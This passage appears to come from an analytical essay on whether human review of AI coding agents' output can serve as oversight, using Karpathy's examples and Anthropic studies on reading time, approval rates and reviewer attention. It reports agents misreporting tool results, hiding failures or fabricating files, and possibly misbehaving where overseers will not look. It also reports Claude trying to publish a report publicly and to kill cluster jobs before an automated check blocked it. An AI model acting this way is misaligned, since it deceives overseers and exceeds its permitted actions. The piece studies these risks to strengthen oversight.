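This is good evidence that running code is a better check than judging its appearance, but the comparison favored running it. Reddy M and Karmakar defined quality as the share of eight input–output examples that a program got right, so running the code measured quality exactly as they defined it. The tests for a real product measure only part of what its owner wants.

Karpathy gave an example from MenuGen, his app for illustrating restaurant menus. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe. His agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who used a different address for each would pay and receive nothing. A test that used the same address for both would pass despite the bug, even if it were an end-to-end test of the kind Osmani recommends. A property-based test that generated the two addresses separately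 would probably find the bug, but only if a person had first stated that each payment must reach the account of the person who made it. Karpathy's solution was for people to take charge of the design and insist on a unique ID for each user.

### Which work can do without a human checker

People can leave the loop when an automated check covers nearly everything they want and they can easily undo any mistake that gets through. Examples include tuning a small model, speeding up a well-tested library, and proving a theorem that someone has already stated correctly. Even then, people choose the score at the start and usually look at the result. Karpathy tried his 20 improvements on a larger model, and the engineer at Shopify threw out the hacks, but neither had to approve each experiment.

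A human checker is much harder to replace when checking includes deciding what counts as right. For example, someone has to decide who should receive a payment, whether a warning is prominent enough, or whether code is simple enough for the next programmer to maintain. Karpathy found agents' code bloated and brittle even when it worked. When he asked agents to simplify a small program for training LLMs, they couldn't.

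Karpathy doesn't think this has to last. In April he said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggested that a council of LLM judges might be good enough to check writing. That may work where mistakes do little harm. For more serious uses, Tolmach and Klaus cite a discouraging result. When LLMs wrote formal specifications that failed to capture what people wanted, LLM judges missed a quarter of the failures.

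Karpathy also described a limit that better verifiers would not remove. He quoted a tweet he kept thinking about: "You can outsource your thinking, but you can't outsource your understanding." He felt he was becoming a bottleneck again in knowing what to build, why it was worth building and how to direct his agents. In the MenuGen case, reading every line of code would not have helped a programmer who didn't know that people use more than one email address.

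## Can human checking keep AI output under control?

Karpathy offered the generation–verification loop as advice on productivity and product design. He wanted a person to catch the mistakes of an assistant that might miss a security hole but wasn't trying to deceive its reviewer. Many institutions now rely on human oversight, a more demanding job in which people must be able to notice, stop and correct what an AI system does wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that the European Union's AI Act makes such oversight a primary defence against risk. An overseer may face a system that hides or misreports what it did. Karpathy didn't claim that his loop would handle that, so anyone who wants to use it as a safety measure has to argue that it would.

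A fault gets through unless a person sees what the AI did, has time to check it, can tell good work from bad, and can stop or reverse what is wrong. Suppose reviewers can see 90% of faults, examine 90% of those, recognise 90% of the ones they examine and stop 90% of the ones they recognise. They then stop 0.9⁴ of all faults, or about 66%. The weakest step also limits the total, so reviewers who examine only a fifth of the faults can't stop more than a fifth, however expert they are.

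### Seeing the output

A diff shows every line an agent changed, but not the approaches it abandoned or the information it couldn't find. Reviewers often depend on the agent's own summary to learn about these.

Those summaries aren't always accurate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents sometimes invent tools that don't exist or misrepresent what a real tool returned, and that the consequences can spread through a multi-step plan. When several agents work together, one may also fail to pass on information that another needs.

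Suppose someone asks an agent for a sales forecast based on five regional files, and the agent can find only four. If it makes the forecast anyway and doesn't mention the missing file, the result may look complete, and the reviewer would have to count the regions to notice. This can happen even if the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research on more serious cases, in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for unavailable ones or fabricating files. They also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could misbehave only there. That would undermine the 66% calculation, because a reviewer who sees 90% of an honest assistant's faults might see almost none of the faults a deceptive system hides.

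### Time to read it

Anthropic's employees already get more output from their agents than they can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the company's own workforce and found that by August, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary in Korean. The agent hours cover sessions that employees started themselves, add up the time of agents working in parallel and leave out waits of more than 30 minutes. For employees' hours, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week. The ratio compares only working time and doesn't measure the amount or value of the work.

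Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, assuming 0.75 words per token (the unit of text an LLM produces) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Non-technical employees would need about half the working week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the weekly figures by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

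Nobody needs to read every word an agent produces, so the estimate overstates the task in that respect. But 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and someone looking for a security hole in code reads much more slowly. Even if the engineering figure were ten times too high, reading the output would still take a working week.

The study also has some reassuring evidence about quality. The researchers compared code that agents and people wrote for the same employee, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. PyTorchKR reports no difference in how often people later deleted or reverted it. That suggests agents' ordinary mistakes were no worse than people's, though the comparison can't account for faults that nobody has noticed.

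All this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, studying its own use of a product it sells. Anthropic did not release the raw data. The company had also tripled in size within a year, which makes the effects of AI harder to isolate. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays criticism of the report's motives and framing from researchers quoted in the Guardian, shortly before the company's expected stock-market listing. The reading-time estimate is less vulnerable to that criticism than the productivity claims, because it is simple arithmetic and does little to make the product look good. Companies that use agents less will have less to read.

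### Attention

Having time to check AI output doesn't guarantee that people will pay attention to it. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, quotes a complaint from one employee in the study. Hochstein quotes another, who compared the agents to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. This doesn't prove that users approve requests without reading them, because most requests are harmless. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they do push back on what to build.

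Anthropic tested what people miss by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

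An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped only six that it would have let through, so adding human approval would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they were probably less careful than engineers working on their own company's payment system would be. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and a subtle fault would be harder to spot. The result is strong evidence against relying on a long series of small approvals, but much weaker evidence about careful code review.

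Experienced users have partly abandoned such approvals anyway. Pinkston (2026), in *Anthropic Study Reveals AI Agents Run 45 Minutes Autonomously as Trust Builds*, reports on an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New Claude Code users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something seems unusual.

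Part of the change may come from users' settings. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default. Some users may have changed this to suit a preference they already had, according to the study's text as reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Interrupting can also be a better use of attention than approving everything, provided the user notices when something goes wrong. The figures count only the interruptions people made, so they don't measure how often people should have interrupted but didn't.

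### Telling good from bad

A reviewer must be able to recognise faults as well as pay attention. Many people are optimistic about this because checking work seems easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made this case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that people can tell who is winning a game they couldn't play well, and can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Reviewing a scientific paper takes hours, while the research may have taken months. Leike also pointed to NP, the class of computational problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. He hoped that evaluating alignment research done by AI would likewise be easier for people than producing it.

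John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejected this as a general rule in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He argued that NP is a misleading guide because it contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample was the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes running. Writing such a program is trivial, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

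Wentworth's example refutes the general rule, but a reviewer doesn't have to accept every kind of program. A company could require each loop to repeat a fixed number of times and reject any program that isn't clearly going to stop. It would lose some good programs, but the rest would be easy to check. This works when the reviewer knows what evidence to demand. Leike's smartphone example, by contrast, understates how hard checking can be. Buyers can compare cameras and battery life, but most couldn't tell if a phone was secretly sending their messages to someone else.

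The loop needs checking to take less time than doing the work by hand and to catch the errors that matter, but checking doesn't have to be easier than generation in every case. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 15 minutes to check, the AI makes a serious mistake 10% of the time, and the reviewer catches 80% of those mistakes. Then 2% of tasks go out with a serious mistake. If each mistake takes ten hours to fix, that adds an average of 12 minutes per task, for a total of 27 minutes, and the loop is worth using. If each takes 100 hours, the average total rises to 135 minutes, and doing the work by hand is better. The break-even point is 37.5 hours per mistake, assuming that repairs before release take no time and that a person doing the work by hand would make no serious mistakes.

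Recent experiments on language models support Leike's view for one kind of task. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it themselves. Later training on unrelated facts also weakened their ability to judge answers less than their ability to produce them. But after the models were trained on a changed version of a fact, they gave the new answer and still accepted the old one as correct too.

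Davidson and colleagues distinguish such factual checks from computational ones, like testing a solution to an equation, and aesthetic ones, where no objective measure exists. An advantage in recognising facts doesn't establish one in judging a program's design. The experiment also tested models, so it doesn't measure how well people check, but it includes a correction that is useful for measuring any checker. If 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, someone who accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so a useful checker has to do better than that.

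Judgement may be the hardest thing to check. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, imagine a senior engineer using an AI assistant that reviews code. She can check its factual claims against the documentation, but not whether it struck the right balance between speed and readability. Liu and colleagues propose recording the AI's reasoning, evidence and limits in a form that people can inspect and endorse for later users. This would make good reasons reusable, but the reasoning a model states may not be what led to its answer. Liu and colleagues themselves cite research showing that it often isn't.

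### Whether the skill lasts

People learn to recognise bad work partly by doing the work themselves, and agents give them fewer chances to do it. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

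Studies link sustained use of AI with weaker critical thinking and vigilance, and early evidence suggests that people who write essays with an LLM show less brain connectivity. In other research, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that many participants in an earlier Anthropic study feared losing deeper skills, such as writing and critiquing code.

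This evidence doesn't yet show how fast reviewers lose their skill, or whether they regain it. The developers may have taken shortcuts because they lacked time, not because they had lost the ability, and writing essays is different from reviewing code. A more direct test would follow two groups of reviewers for a year, one of which regularly worked without AI, and measure how many planted faults each group caught. Until then, the risk is plausible enough to take seriously, particularly if companies hire fewer beginners. Hochstein points out that an industry without junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%.

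Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor checking can make the AI worse. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate models. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals rewards that kind of output, which makes the next review even less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies that include having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, practise regularly without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. They also suggest that organisations plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them, and avoid having people approve work they benefit from. They don't expect any single measure to be enough.

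Some of these remedies deliberately slow the reviewer down, whereas Karpathy praised software that lets a programmer accept a change with one keystroke. The two approaches needn't conflict if the slow checks are few. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automating checks that don't need judgement, and want agents to finish a logical unit of work and present it as one diff. That would leave people with fewer decisions and more time for each. The researchers acknowledge, though, that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

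### Stopping and undoing

A programmer can throw away a bad diff before it does any harm, but an agent with access to live systems may act before anyone has read its output. Anthropic describes two cases in which an automated check blocked Claude's actions. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, it tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of processors.

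Git can restore an earlier version of the code, but it can't make a published document secret again, and payments and emails are also hard to take back. In a 2026 incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a human reviewer stopped a harmful contribution by an agent. This shows that review can work as a safeguard, though one success isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

### Making human checks count

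Defenders of human checking can accept most of these criticisms and still argue for it, as long as organisations change what they ask reviewers to do. Small steps limit the damage from any single missed fault. Reversible actions give people time to find a mistake later, for instance when an agent works on a copy of a database instead of the original.

Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent's account. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions, which should show if it claimed to run tests that it never ran. They also suggest giving agents some tasks that can't be completed, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether they report the problem. This checks for omissions like the missing regional file in the sales forecast. The log has to be kept where the agent can't alter it, for the same reason that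 an automated verifier does.

Defenders would also concentrate review where the stakes are highest. An engineer with ten hours a week for reading would cover 2.4% of the 424 hours of output. A random selection of that size would include about 2.4% of the faults, but ten hours spent on logins, payments and changes to live systems might cover most of the places where a fault could do serious harm. Anthropic argues for its automated check but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

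A deceptive system could learn which areas people inspect and misbehave elsewhere, so some checks should be random. If an agent does 50 bad jobs and reviewers examine a random 5% of all its work, the chance that they examine at least one bad job is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If it does only one, they will miss it 95% of the time. Random checks are therefore a good way to discover repeated misbehavior, but they are unlikely to prevent a single disaster. Where one action could do irreversible harm, it is safer to withhold the necessary access until a person approves it, and to keep such requests rare enough that people still read them.
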